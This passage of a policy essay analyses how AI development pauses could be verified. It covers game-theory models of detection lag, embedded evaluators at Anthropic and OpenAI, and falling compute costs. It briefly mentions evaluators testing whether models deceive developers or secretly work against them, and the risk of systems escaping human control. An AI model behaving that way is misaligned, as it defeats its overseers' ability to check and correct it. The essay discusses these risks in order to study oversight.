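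Amodei wrote that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. If an accident in China could harm Americans badly enough, the United States would have a reason to pay for Chinese restraint, however far ahead it was. The model makes an exception for such accidents. That reason depends on American leaders sharing Amodei's view of the risk.

The United States could reduce the tension by relaxing the controls in stages as China accepts limits that both sides can verify. In November, Washington tightened them instead. A rule that took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting requires licences for data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, even from third countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues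 Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as closing a way around the existing chip restrictions.

Rented computing could be a useful bargaining tool for the United States, which can cut off access to a data centre much more easily than it can recover chips it has shipped. Since the new rule requires licences, Washington could grant them in return for restraint. The chips now on offer may be less useful. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy, and that Chinese companies were ordering few of them while they tried to build their own. China would probably want better chips, and the United States would have to consider what China could do with them if the pause broke down.

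## How late detection can come before an agreement fails

Any developer that agrees to pause can break the agreement in secret. The others will probably find out eventually, because a company that wants to earn money from a stronger model has to release it at some point. How much the defector gains depends on how long detection takes. In the basic version of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, two firms watch each other and respond immediately, so the detection lag is zero.

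### What a secret head start is worth

Later in the paper, Fudenberg and Koh add a lag to the model. Each firm now keeps a new system internal for a fixed time *L* before releasing it. Until then, the rival can't see the system, and it brings in no profit and creates no danger. Both firms begin by pacing. Each keeps pacing as long as everything it sees is consistent with the other pacing, and races forever once it sees otherwise.

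A firm that starts racing in secret therefore races for a time *L* while its rival is still pacing. The rival then sees a system that is too advanced for a firm that is pacing, and starts racing from behind. Since both firms now move at full speed, the defector keeps its lead of (1 − *g*)*L* permanently.

With the values from the earlier example (α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5) and a constant hazard λ above the safety line, cheating is worth

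(1 − e^(−*aL*))/*a* + e^(−*aL*)/*b*, where *a* = 1.5 + λ and *b* = 2 + λ.

The first term is what the defector earns while its rival is still pacing, and the second is what it earns in the race that follows. If *L* is zero, the formula gives 1/*b*, the value of an ordinary race. As *L* grows, it approaches 1/*a*, the value of racing against a rival that never finds out. Pacing is worth 0.4. The longest lag at which the agreement holds, *L*\*, makes cheating worth 0.4 as well.

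| Hazard (λ) | Cheating, if the rival sees it at once | Cheating, if the rival never sees it | Longest lag (*L*\*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.435 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 0.334 | 0.402 | 1.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.400 | No limit |

At a hazard of 0.9, a firm that cheated for 0.61 units of time before being detected would end up earning about two and a half times as much as its rival. Cheating would also start a race that might end both firms' profits, and at that detection lag, the expected loss from the race equals the gain from cheating.

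If one unit of time is ten years, the firms can tolerate a detection lag of about six years at a hazard of 0.9 and about ten months at 0.6. If it is one year, those lags shrink to about seven months and one month. Because the unit is arbitrary, only the comparison applies to real companies. Parties that fear disaster less must be able to detect cheating faster. In this example, firms facing a hazard of 0.6 must detect it about seven times as fast as firms facing 0.9.

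At or above the upper cutoff of 1.0, the agreement holds however late detection comes. Racing adds 1.0 to the growth rate of a firm's profits, and the hazard takes away at least that much, so a firm would not want to race even if its rival never noticed. Below the lower cutoff of 0.5, pacing fails even when detection is instant.

An agreement can survive slower detection when safety work is faster. If safety moved at 0.6 of full speed instead of 0.5, the longest tolerable lag at a hazard of 0.6 would rise from 0.09 to 0.28. Stronger rivalry also lengthens the tolerable lag here. Raising β from 1 to 1.8 makes a head start more valuable, but it also makes the race after discovery worse, and the longest tolerable lag rises to 0.26.

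Quick detection makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh prove that joint racing is also an equilibrium outcome, however long detection takes. If two equally advanced firms are racing and one slows down, the other still sets the frontier, so the first firm loses profit and nobody is any safer.

### When nobody notices a stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, firms stop permanently, but a rival doesn't notice the stop right away. A firm that has stopped wants its rival to know, since the rival may then stop too. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the news arrives after a random delay and proves that the firm has stopped. Until then, the rival can't tell whether the firm has stopped or is still racing.

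In one of the paper's examples, the hazard is 1.0 for as long as either firm continues, high enough that both would stop immediately if each could observe the other perfectly. In units of present profits, each firm gets 10 if they stop together and 1.18 if they race forever. A firm that stops first gets less than 10, because its rival keeps advancing and prolongs the hazard until it learns that the first firm has stopped.

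If news that one firm has stopped takes more than 15 units of time on average to reach its rival, racing forever becomes self-enforcing. Neither firm gains by stopping first, because the rival would race until it heard, and the news would have less than a one-in-sixteen chance of arriving before the disaster. There is also an equilibrium in which both firms stop, so slow news makes endless racing possible but not certain.

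With faster news, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but each firm would rather stop second. If news takes one unit of time on average, stopping first is worth 4.68, while a firm whose rival has stopped gets 6.88 by continuing until it hears of the stop. The firms may therefore each hold out for a while, hoping the other stops first. At an average delay of 0.1, the two values are 8.90 and 9.53, so a firm gains much less by holding out. The firms still lose as much as before when both keep racing, and the expected overrun shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

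### Doubting that the rival will ever stop

The model so far assumes each firm knows that the other is rational and will stop when it hears that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh next let each firm suspect that the other is a "crazy" type that never stops. A developer that saw no danger in AI would behave the same way, even if its managers were rational.

The outcome then depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational. With an average delay of two units of time, the example has three zones:

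- Below about 9%, every equilibrium is a race that continues until disaster.
- Between about 9% and 17%, rational firms may stop together immediately, or they may race forever.
- Above about 17%, a firm gains by stopping first if its rival seems likely enough to hold out. This limits the chance that two rational firms never stop to at most 40% when trust is at 25%, and about 4% when trust is at 50%.

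These thresholds are low because, in the example, stopping together is more than eight times as valuable as racing. They would be higher if the firms gained less from stopping. Distrust does more damage than delay alone, because late detection adds a bad equilibrium but keeps the good one when firms are sure of each other's rationality, while low enough trust leaves only bad equilibria.

### How faster news can undo an early stop

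At some levels of trust, as monitoring improves, an early stop becomes impossible and then possible again. This is because firms can either stop together on an agreed date or have one stop first and let the other follow.

A firm due to stop on an agreed date may be tempted to continue until it has proof that its rival has stopped, in case the rival never does. If the proof would take a long time to arrive, waiting is too dangerous, so the firm stops on the date. Faster detection makes waiting less dangerous, so both firms wait and the agreement fails. But a firm that stops first benefits from faster detection, because a rational rival follows it sooner.

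The table gives a firm's expected payoffs when it thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. The columns for stopping together and for waiting assume that a rational rival stops on the agreed date. The column for stopping first assumes that a rational rival races until it hears that the firm has stopped.

| Average delay of news | Stop together | Wait for proof | Stop first | Race forever | What can happen |
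|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 | Both stop together, or both race |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 | Both race |
| 0.25 | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 | One stops first and the other follows |

The joint stop fails once the average delay falls below about 2.3, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.56. Between those two values, the firms always race, even though they are better informed than at longer delays. Below 0.56, the recovery is only partial. At a delay of 0.25, two rational firms could still race forever with a probability of up to 56%. If trust is below about 5%, faster news doesn't help, however short the delay.

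This result depends on stops being permanent. A firm that stops on the agreed date and then learns that its rival is still racing can do nothing about it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the firm could start racing again, which would punish the rival for waiting. A shorter lag never makes pacing harder to sustain in that model. Better monitoring is therefore less of a risk for developers that plan a reversible pause than for those that plan a permanent stop. Developers that plan a permanent stop could agree in advance who stops first, so that neither is waiting for the other.

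### The gap between internal and released models

The lag in Fudenberg and Koh's first model is the time between building a system and releasing it. Among real companies, this lag keeps rivals from seeing much of what they would need to know. Testing released models shows roughly how advanced a company was when it finished them, but gives little information about what it is training now.

The model also leaves out the effects of using AI systems before they are released. Companies use unreleased systems to speed up their own research, so a secret head start may grow before anyone sees it. That makes cheating more attractive and shortens the detection delay an agreement can survive. Using these systems also carries risks, as OpenAI's July hacking incident showed, so a defector could endanger everyone before its rivals knew it had defected.

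Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses that incident to argue against the usual practice of having outsiders test the final version of a model shortly before release. The problem arose much earlier in development, so such a test could not have caught it. Apollo, which tests whether AI systems deceive their developers, adds that some of the worst risks depend on company procedures that testing the model alone cannot reveal, such as whether monitoring covers every internal use of a model.

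### Embedded evaluators since September

Amodei wants AI companies to admit outsiders called embedded evaluators, who would check whether a company kept its commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. His September essay committed Anthropic to taking them in immediately, whatever its competitors did. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and called them the key to verifying any promise to pace.

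Fudenberg and Koh draw the same conclusion from their model. An evaluator that reports on unreleased systems shortens or removes the detection lag, so firms can keep pacing at hazards where they otherwise could not. A firm can therefore gain by admitting an evaluator. But an evaluator at Anthropic only shortens the time in which Anthropic could cheat unnoticed. That reassures OpenAI but gives Anthropic no information about OpenAI, so a pacing agreement needs evaluators at both firms.

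Anthropic's main evaluator is METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) reports that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees had desks and equipment at Anthropic, which could require them to remove some sensitive findings from what they published.

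Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. On 16 November, the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. Each evaluator gets the material that OpenAI thinks its assessment needs. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models could secretly work against their developers.

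Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may ask for confidential evidence to be removed, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. These first assessments cover alignment and safeguards. They may reveal a dangerous training run, but they were not designed to measure whether OpenAI is speeding up. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI later released data on its models' perplexity (a measure of how well they predict text) over time, which bears more directly on that question.

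### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic gives the best indication so far of what an embedded evaluator can detect. Its staff spent eleven weeks there, from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal figures on model performance, training compute and staffing, which no outsider could have obtained by testing a released model.

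The evaluators concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as in the period from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on tasks with clear answers. AP (2026) reported the result as a sign of rapid acceleration amid calls for a slowdown. The evaluators tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the evaluators did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models, so "employee-like" access still had limits in this assessment.

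In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private report that METR saw. There it gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. An outsider who read only the public report could easily have thought the speedup was smaller.

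In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, sixteen weeks later. Anthropic had broken no agreement, but the delay shows how long such news can take to reach the public even when a company cooperates.

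Whether sixteen weeks is too long depends on quantities that nobody has measured. If one unit of time in the worked example lasts a year, firms could tolerate that lag at a hazard of 0.9 but not at 0.6. If one unit lasts ten years, they could tolerate the lag at either hazard. The acceleration that METR found could matter even more than the lag. If racing raised capability twice as fast as in the example, while safety work kept its old pace and the hazard stayed at 0.9, the lower cutoff would rise from 0.5 to 1.5. Firms would then not keep pacing even if they could detect cheating instantly. But faster development might well raise the hazard too, which would make pacing easier to sustain.

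### What evaluators still cannot settle

A change of speed is hard to measure even with access. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true acceleration had been nearer 1.3 or 3. Its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and a version that included other developers' models gave 1.4. In the worked example, a firm that races moves twice as fast as one that paces. An evaluator with METR's data could have trouble telling the two apart until it had many months of results, and those months would count towards the lag.

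Evaluators can check dates and actions more quickly than they can estimate how fast a company is improving. For example, they could confirm from company records whether Anthropic had kept to its 14-day wait. An agreement that limits particular actions is therefore easier to monitor than one that limits overall progress, although it may miss progress from work the rules do not mention.

Secrecy limits what evaluators can pass on. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The evidence that would best reassure a rival would also help it compete, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. METR could still share its broadest conclusions freely and say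 where they depended on material it had to leave out. A rival that trusted METR might need only its statement that Anthropic was keeping to an agreed limit.

But an evaluator can make such a statement only if the limit is clear. Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, doubts that companies and evaluators are ready for this. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety. She worries that talk of verifying such efforts is "putting the cart before the horse", because companies rarely make precise claims that an outsider could prove false. A pacing agreement that ties capability to safety would also depend on measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control, and there is no settled way to do that.

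Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and let evaluators try to confirm or refute them. It warns that the scheme may achieve little if evaluators lack access or staff, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions. For a pause, the findings must also reach competitors in time for them to respond. METR publishes its conclusions when it finishes an assessment, which could be too late.

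An embedded evaluator also sees only the company that has let it in. A developer with no evaluators could exceed an agreed limit undetected until it released something or somebody noticed by other means.

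## How cheap compute multiplies possible defectors

Any developer that could train a frontier model is a possible defector, whether or not it has let evaluators in. Few can today, mainly because training one takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. As the number of chips needed falls, a pause lasting years will have to restrain more companies and governments, and any of them could break it with a smaller project than they would need today.

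### Three trends and their latest rates

Chips do more for each dollar, which lowers a defector's costs. Better training methods get the same result from fewer operations, which lowers costs further and reduces the number of chips a defector needs, along with the electricity and floor space that could reveal it. The world's stock of chips also keeps growing, which puts chips in more hands even if prices and methods stay the same.

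Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown about 49% a year since 2023, after inflation, which means it doubles every 1.7 years. It hardly rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The estimate uses peak speeds from specification sheets, which real training runs do not reach.

The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October 2026. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. In November it estimated that total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, while capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold. A defector that trained a model could therefore run more copies of it than before.

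Progress in training methods is much harder to measure, because few developers publish how much compute they used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found the compute needed for a given level of performance fell two- to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds four- and fivefold gains in two families of Meta's Llama models, with margins of error ranging from no gain to tenfold.

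Anson Ho reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026. His best guess, counting all stages of training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, has published a higher figure. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute any model has used to reach each level of capability, and finds that this amount halves about every two months. The later models may have learned from earlier ones that used more compute, so the figure is a better guide to matching an existing capability than to reaching a new one.

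### How many chips a frontier model needs

Suppose a frontier model takes 10²⁶ operations to train. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, it completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so the developer needs about 32,000 chips to train the model in that time. If better methods cut the operations needed threefold each year, then after three years the same result takes one twenty-seventh of the compute, or about 1,200 of the same chips.

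The answer depends heavily on the annual rate.

| Compute needed falls each year by | Chips after one year | Chips after three years | Years until 1,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Ho's range) | 16,000 | 4,000 | 5.0 |
| 3× | 11,000 | 1,200 | 3.2 |
| 6× | 5,400 | 150 | 1.9 |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 3,200 | 32 | 1.5 |
| 50× (high end of Ho's range) | 640 | Less than one | 0.9 |

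If inspectors assume that methods improve threefold a year and the true rate is tenfold, after three years they will be looking for clusters 37 times as large as a defector needs. The bottom row is hard to believe over three years, since methods cannot keep improving at that speed indefinitely, but even one year at that rate would disrupt most verification plans.

Cheaper chips add to the effect. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 cost $26,000 in 2025. At that price, 32,000 chips cost about $840 million, not counting servers, buildings and power. After three years at the threefold rate, 1,200 chips would be enough. They would cost $31 million at the 2025 price, or about $9 million with better performance per dollar. At the tenfold rate, with the same improvement, the cost would be about $250,000, which a small company could afford.

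The growing stock of chips then determines how many organisations could try. If the world has the equivalent of 20 million H100s, that is enough for about 600 of these training runs at once. If each year the stock grew 2.6-fold and methods improved threefold, it would be enough for about 300,000 after three years. Most chips would be busy with other work, but anyone planning a pause has to take account of everyone who could redirect them. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute already lies outside frontier development.

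Even if each developer is unlikely to defect, at least one probably will if there are enough of them. Suppose each has a 2% chance of defecting in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one defects that year is about 10% with five developers, 64% with 50, and nearly 100% with 500. This matters most if a single defector can endanger everyone.

### Whether costs would keep falling during a pause

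These calculations assume that methods would improve as fast during a pause as they do in a race. There are reasons to doubt this. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the efficiency gains of 2012 to 2023 by removing individual innovations from small models and measuring the effect. An earlier study had estimated the total gain at 22,000-fold, but these small-scale experiments could account for less than 100-fold.

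Their explanation is that some improvements help large models much more than small ones. Suppose a new design needs a tenth of the old design's compute for a small model and a hundredth for a large one. As companies build larger models, their measured efficiency rises from 10 times the old design's to 100 times, though nobody has invented anything new. A developer that already uses the new design still needs as much compute as before for a given model.

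Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency at the scale of 2023's models had improved about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. They attribute 88% of this, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes: the move to the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that measured progress would therefore have been much smaller if compute had not grown. A pause that kept companies from building larger models would end this source of gains.

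A pause would probably not end all efficiency gains. The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ operations, and the results for large models are extrapolations across five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities improved over the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Ho thinks better data explains that more easily, and companies could keep improving their data during a pause. He also notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does far better on a broad test of knowledge than GPT-3 did in 2020, though both models used the same amount of compute. OpenAI's record on that test implies that the compute needed for a given score fell two- to fivefold a year.

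A pause could also slow the research itself. Some methods show their value only in large experiments, so a developer that cannot run such experiments may never find them. Leading companies also discover many of the improvements that others later use. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, observe that these companies now publish little about their methods, which spread mainly through leaks, independent discovery and staff who change jobs. If the leaders stopped this research, other developers would have fewer new methods to pick up.

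A paused company can still make its existing models cheaper to run, and customers would reward it for doing so. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of using AI at a given level of performance has fallen five- to tenfold a year on several kinds of benchmark, with better algorithms contributing about threefold. Some of what a company learned from this work would also help others train models, so the parties to a pause have to decide whether to stop efficiency research as well. If stopping it slowed the annual fall in the number of chips needed from tenfold to twofold, a defector who would need 32,000 chips today would need 4,000 after three years instead of 32.

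### Why efficiency helps leaders until they stop

Better methods and cheaper chips help large developers too. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect, in which a given level of performance costs less over time, from a performance effect, in which a given budget buys more performance. A small developer can afford to build a system that only the leader could build a few years earlier, but by then the leader has a more capable one.

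Leaders have also been increasing their budgets. The most compute-intensive training runs have grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Cheap compute alone would therefore not let most small developers catch up in an open race.

During a pause, the performance effect stops at the frontier while the access effect continues. Pilz and colleagues describe something similar when a technology reaches a performance ceiling. Software that recognises handwritten digits was already more than 99% accurate in the early 2000s, so the best developers had little left to gain and others could catch up. A pause imposes such a ceiling deliberately. Suppose a small developer has one hundredth of the compute that went into the leader's best model. If both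 continue and improve at the same rate, the small developer stays a hundredfold behind. If the leader stops, the small developer catches up in about four years when methods improve threefold a year, and in two years when they improve tenfold a year.

The leader would still have its chips, and could resume with better methods and a larger data centre. If its data centre tripled in capacity during a one-year pause and methods became three times as efficient, its next training run could use nine times the effective compute it could have managed before. A small developer would therefore struggle to stay ahead for long. But the leader's restart would be abrupt, and might raise capability faster than the safety work done during the pause had prepared for.

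### Matching the frontier and passing it

A defector that matches a paused frontier may add little to the risk of a more capable system escaping human control, because its system is no more capable than the leader's. But it adds a great deal to the risk of misuse, since it may have removed the safeguards that the leader keeps in place.

Passing the frontier is also harder than matching it. Distillation helps a follower match a stronger model, and in one early case described by Epoch AI it preserved 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. But a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy. The fastest estimates of progress, such as MIRI's sixtyfold, are therefore a better guide to how soon others could match a paused leader than to how soon they could overtake it.

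Suppose passing the frontier by a worrying margin takes ten times the compute of today's best model, which would require 320,000 chips now. After three years, it would require about 12,000 chips if the number needed falls threefold a year, or 320 if it falls tenfold. With a given number of chips, developers would first be able to pass the frontier by this margin about two years after they could first match it at the threefold rate, or one year after at the tenfold rate. The parties to an agreement could use that time to respond if somebody noticed when the frontier had been matched.

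### What open-weight models show about diffusion

The lag of open-weight models gives a rough idea of how quickly capabilities spread in practice. In cybersecurity, the lag looks longer than the four-month average for general ability. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October, when the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and found it four to seven months behind. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models.

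The American government's testing centre, CAISI, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models, so a lag measured in months can still mean a large difference in ability. Even so, if a company withheld a dangerous model for six months, anyone might be able to download a similar one soon afterwards.

These lags show how fast well-funded companies follow the leaders, so they are weaker evidence about a group with 32 chips. Those companies follow this quickly partly by copying the leaders and buying more chips each year, which a pause might restrict. But once someone releases a model's parameters, a defector can use its compute to improve that model instead of training one from scratch, so the example overstates how many chips it would need.

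### What verification rests on

An agreement to limit training compute can draw on chip production records, signs of large data centres, and inspections. Production is the easiest place to start because a few firms make almost all advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. An authority with access to their records could trace each new chip to its buyer. Outsiders have to estimate sales from company accounts. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains that companies usually do not disclose exact sales, so its totals are estimates, often with significant uncertainty.

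Records of new chips don't cover the ones already sold. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, including smuggled chips and those it rents abroad, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. That range is 3 million H100-equivalents wide, more than 90 times what the example training run needs. Governments know more than outside analysts, but they would need a very accurate inventory. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents and inspectors accounted for 99% of them, the missing 200,000 would be enough for six runs today and about 170 after three years at the threefold rate.

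Large data centres are hard to conceal because they use so much land and electricity. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* describes using satellite images and building permits to track their computing power, energy use and construction. Analysts can also study sites in countries that disclose little. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

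These signs get weaker as the cluster shrinks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that chips equivalent to 15 million H100s would draw more than 10 gigawatts, or about 0.7 kilowatts each. At that rate, 32,000 chips draw about 21 megawatts, as much as 18,000 American homes. A cluster of 1,200 draws 0.8 megawatts, which is ordinary for a large commercial building, and 32 chips draw about as much as 18 homes.

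Below that size, verification has to rely more on inspectors and informants. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, MIRI, 2025) has the most detailed plan, a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. Within 120 days, every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared site open to inspection, and governments would update their registers at least every 90 days. Inspectors could also demand access to undeclared sites, and the treaty would protect whistleblowers.

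The draft relies on physical inspection because chips cannot yet report reliably on their own use. Scher and colleagues expect that developing devices secure enough for this would take two to five years, and installing them would take further time. Until then, inspectors would need to know where the chips are.

### How much compute could stay hidden

Scher and colleagues judge that a data centre with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide, and that intelligence services can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. The table lists these judgements alongside the time each cluster would take to match today's frontier, based on the training run in the example.

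| Chips in the cluster | Chance of finding it | Starting today | Starting in two years, at 3× | Starting in two years, at 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Hard to hide | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably findable | 9.5 months | 32 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 8 years | 11 months | 29 days |
| 100 | Perhaps quite difficult | 79 years | 9 years | 9.5 months |

Inspectors would have years to discover a project that needs eight years, but one that needs 29 days could finish before they had arranged a visit, and well within the sixteen weeks that METR's review of Anthropic took to appear. Cheap compute therefore makes a project harder to find and gives others less time to find it. An agreement that could work when it began might fail a few years later, even if its inspectors took no longer to detect violations.

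Scher and colleagues think authorities could locate large data centres within days or weeks, but give no estimate for small ones. Chip smuggling gives some evidence of how much hardware can escape existing controls. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. That many chips would provide about 10% of the training compute China acquired that year. Epoch AI's later estimate is somewhat higher, but the two are consistent within their margins of error.

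Documented cases are much smaller. The research organisation C4ADS (2026) identified 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total, roughly the price of 500 H100s. It says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume because they cover only six months of government records. The report came out in September 2026, at least eight months after the last shipment, although governments may have known of some shipments earlier.

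Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* concludes that smuggling is unlikely to provide the millions of chips China would need to significantly narrow the gap with American companies. But breaking a pause takes far fewer chips than winning a race. If the median estimate is right and most of the chips were comparable to H100s, one year's smuggling would have supplied enough for four clusters of 32,000 chips each. The chips are probably scattered among many buyers, and a state would have to collect them without being noticed, so a secret project would be harder than the total suggests. It would become easier as the number of chips needed fell.

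### Limits that have to fall

A fixed limit on training compute permits more capable models every year. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) finds that proposed treaties generally set lower limits than existing laws. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union imposes extra duties above 10²⁵. Those laws require companies to take precautions, while many of the proposed treaties would ban training above the limit.

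The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring above 10²². It limits further training of existing models to 10²³, since nobody can recall the ones people have downloaded. The 10²⁴ limit would have ruled out several models near the frontier in 2025, and setting it that low gives the treaty a buffer against better methods. If today's frontier takes 10²⁶ operations, the buffer is a hundredfold and would last about four years at the threefold rate or two years at the tenfold rate. After that, a developer could match today's frontier with a permitted run.

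To keep the same effect for three years, the ban's threshold would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²² operations at the threefold annual rate, or to 10²¹ at the tenfold rate. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could do 10²¹ operations in less than a day under the draft's assumptions about chip speed.

The treaty has no fixed schedule for lowering its limits. A technical body would propose changes, and its director could make urgent ones immediately, but these would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep them. Either government could therefore block a tighter limit, and one that benefited from the old limit would have a reason to. The parties could avoid this by making the limit fall automatically unless both agreed to stop it. They would still have to choose a rate, and the limit might become much stricter than necessary if methods stopped improving.

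Other proposals leave the question more open. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) draft a global moratorium on dangerous AI development. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest enforcing a critical threshold either by restricting access to chips or by controlling how the hardware operates. If the limit were built into the hardware, the parties would need a secure way to change it in chips already sold.

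Lowering limits also becomes impractical after a while. Scher and colleagues calculate that if research continues, the smallest cluster that inspectors must monitor shrinks by two-thirds each year. A 16-chip threshold would fall to about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Authorities would eventually have to monitor consumer computers, which the draft describes as morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

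They therefore want governments to restrict research that makes frontier training more efficient. They add that progress can come in jumps, and cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold. A jump that size would cut the number of chips needed in the example from 32,000 to about 4,500, with little warning.

It is doubtful that such a ban would work. Its supporters expect inspectors to be able to interview the people capable of doing this research, who probably number only in the thousands or tens of thousands. That safeguard has weakened since companies began giving much of their research to AI. A ban would now also have to cover what existing models do, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controlling how models are used would be more invasive than controlling training. A ban could still slow the fall in costs, since large companies would struggle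 to hide a research programme from their own staff.

### Which kind of pause suffers more

Over a few months, cheap compute makes little difference to either kind of pause. In six months, the number of chips needed falls from 32,000 to about 19,000 at the threefold rate, or to about 10,000 at the tenfold rate. A large follower that already owns enough chips is a greater threat to a lone leader. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

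They expected a pause by the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, to last longer, perhaps a couple of years, before the next developer caught up. Cheap compute would help that developer. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving roughly 18% for everyone else. If the total stock is 20 million H100-equivalents, that share is 3.6 million, more than 100 times what the example needs. Few of the owners have the staff to train a frontier model today, but better published methods and open-weight models would reduce the expertise they need.

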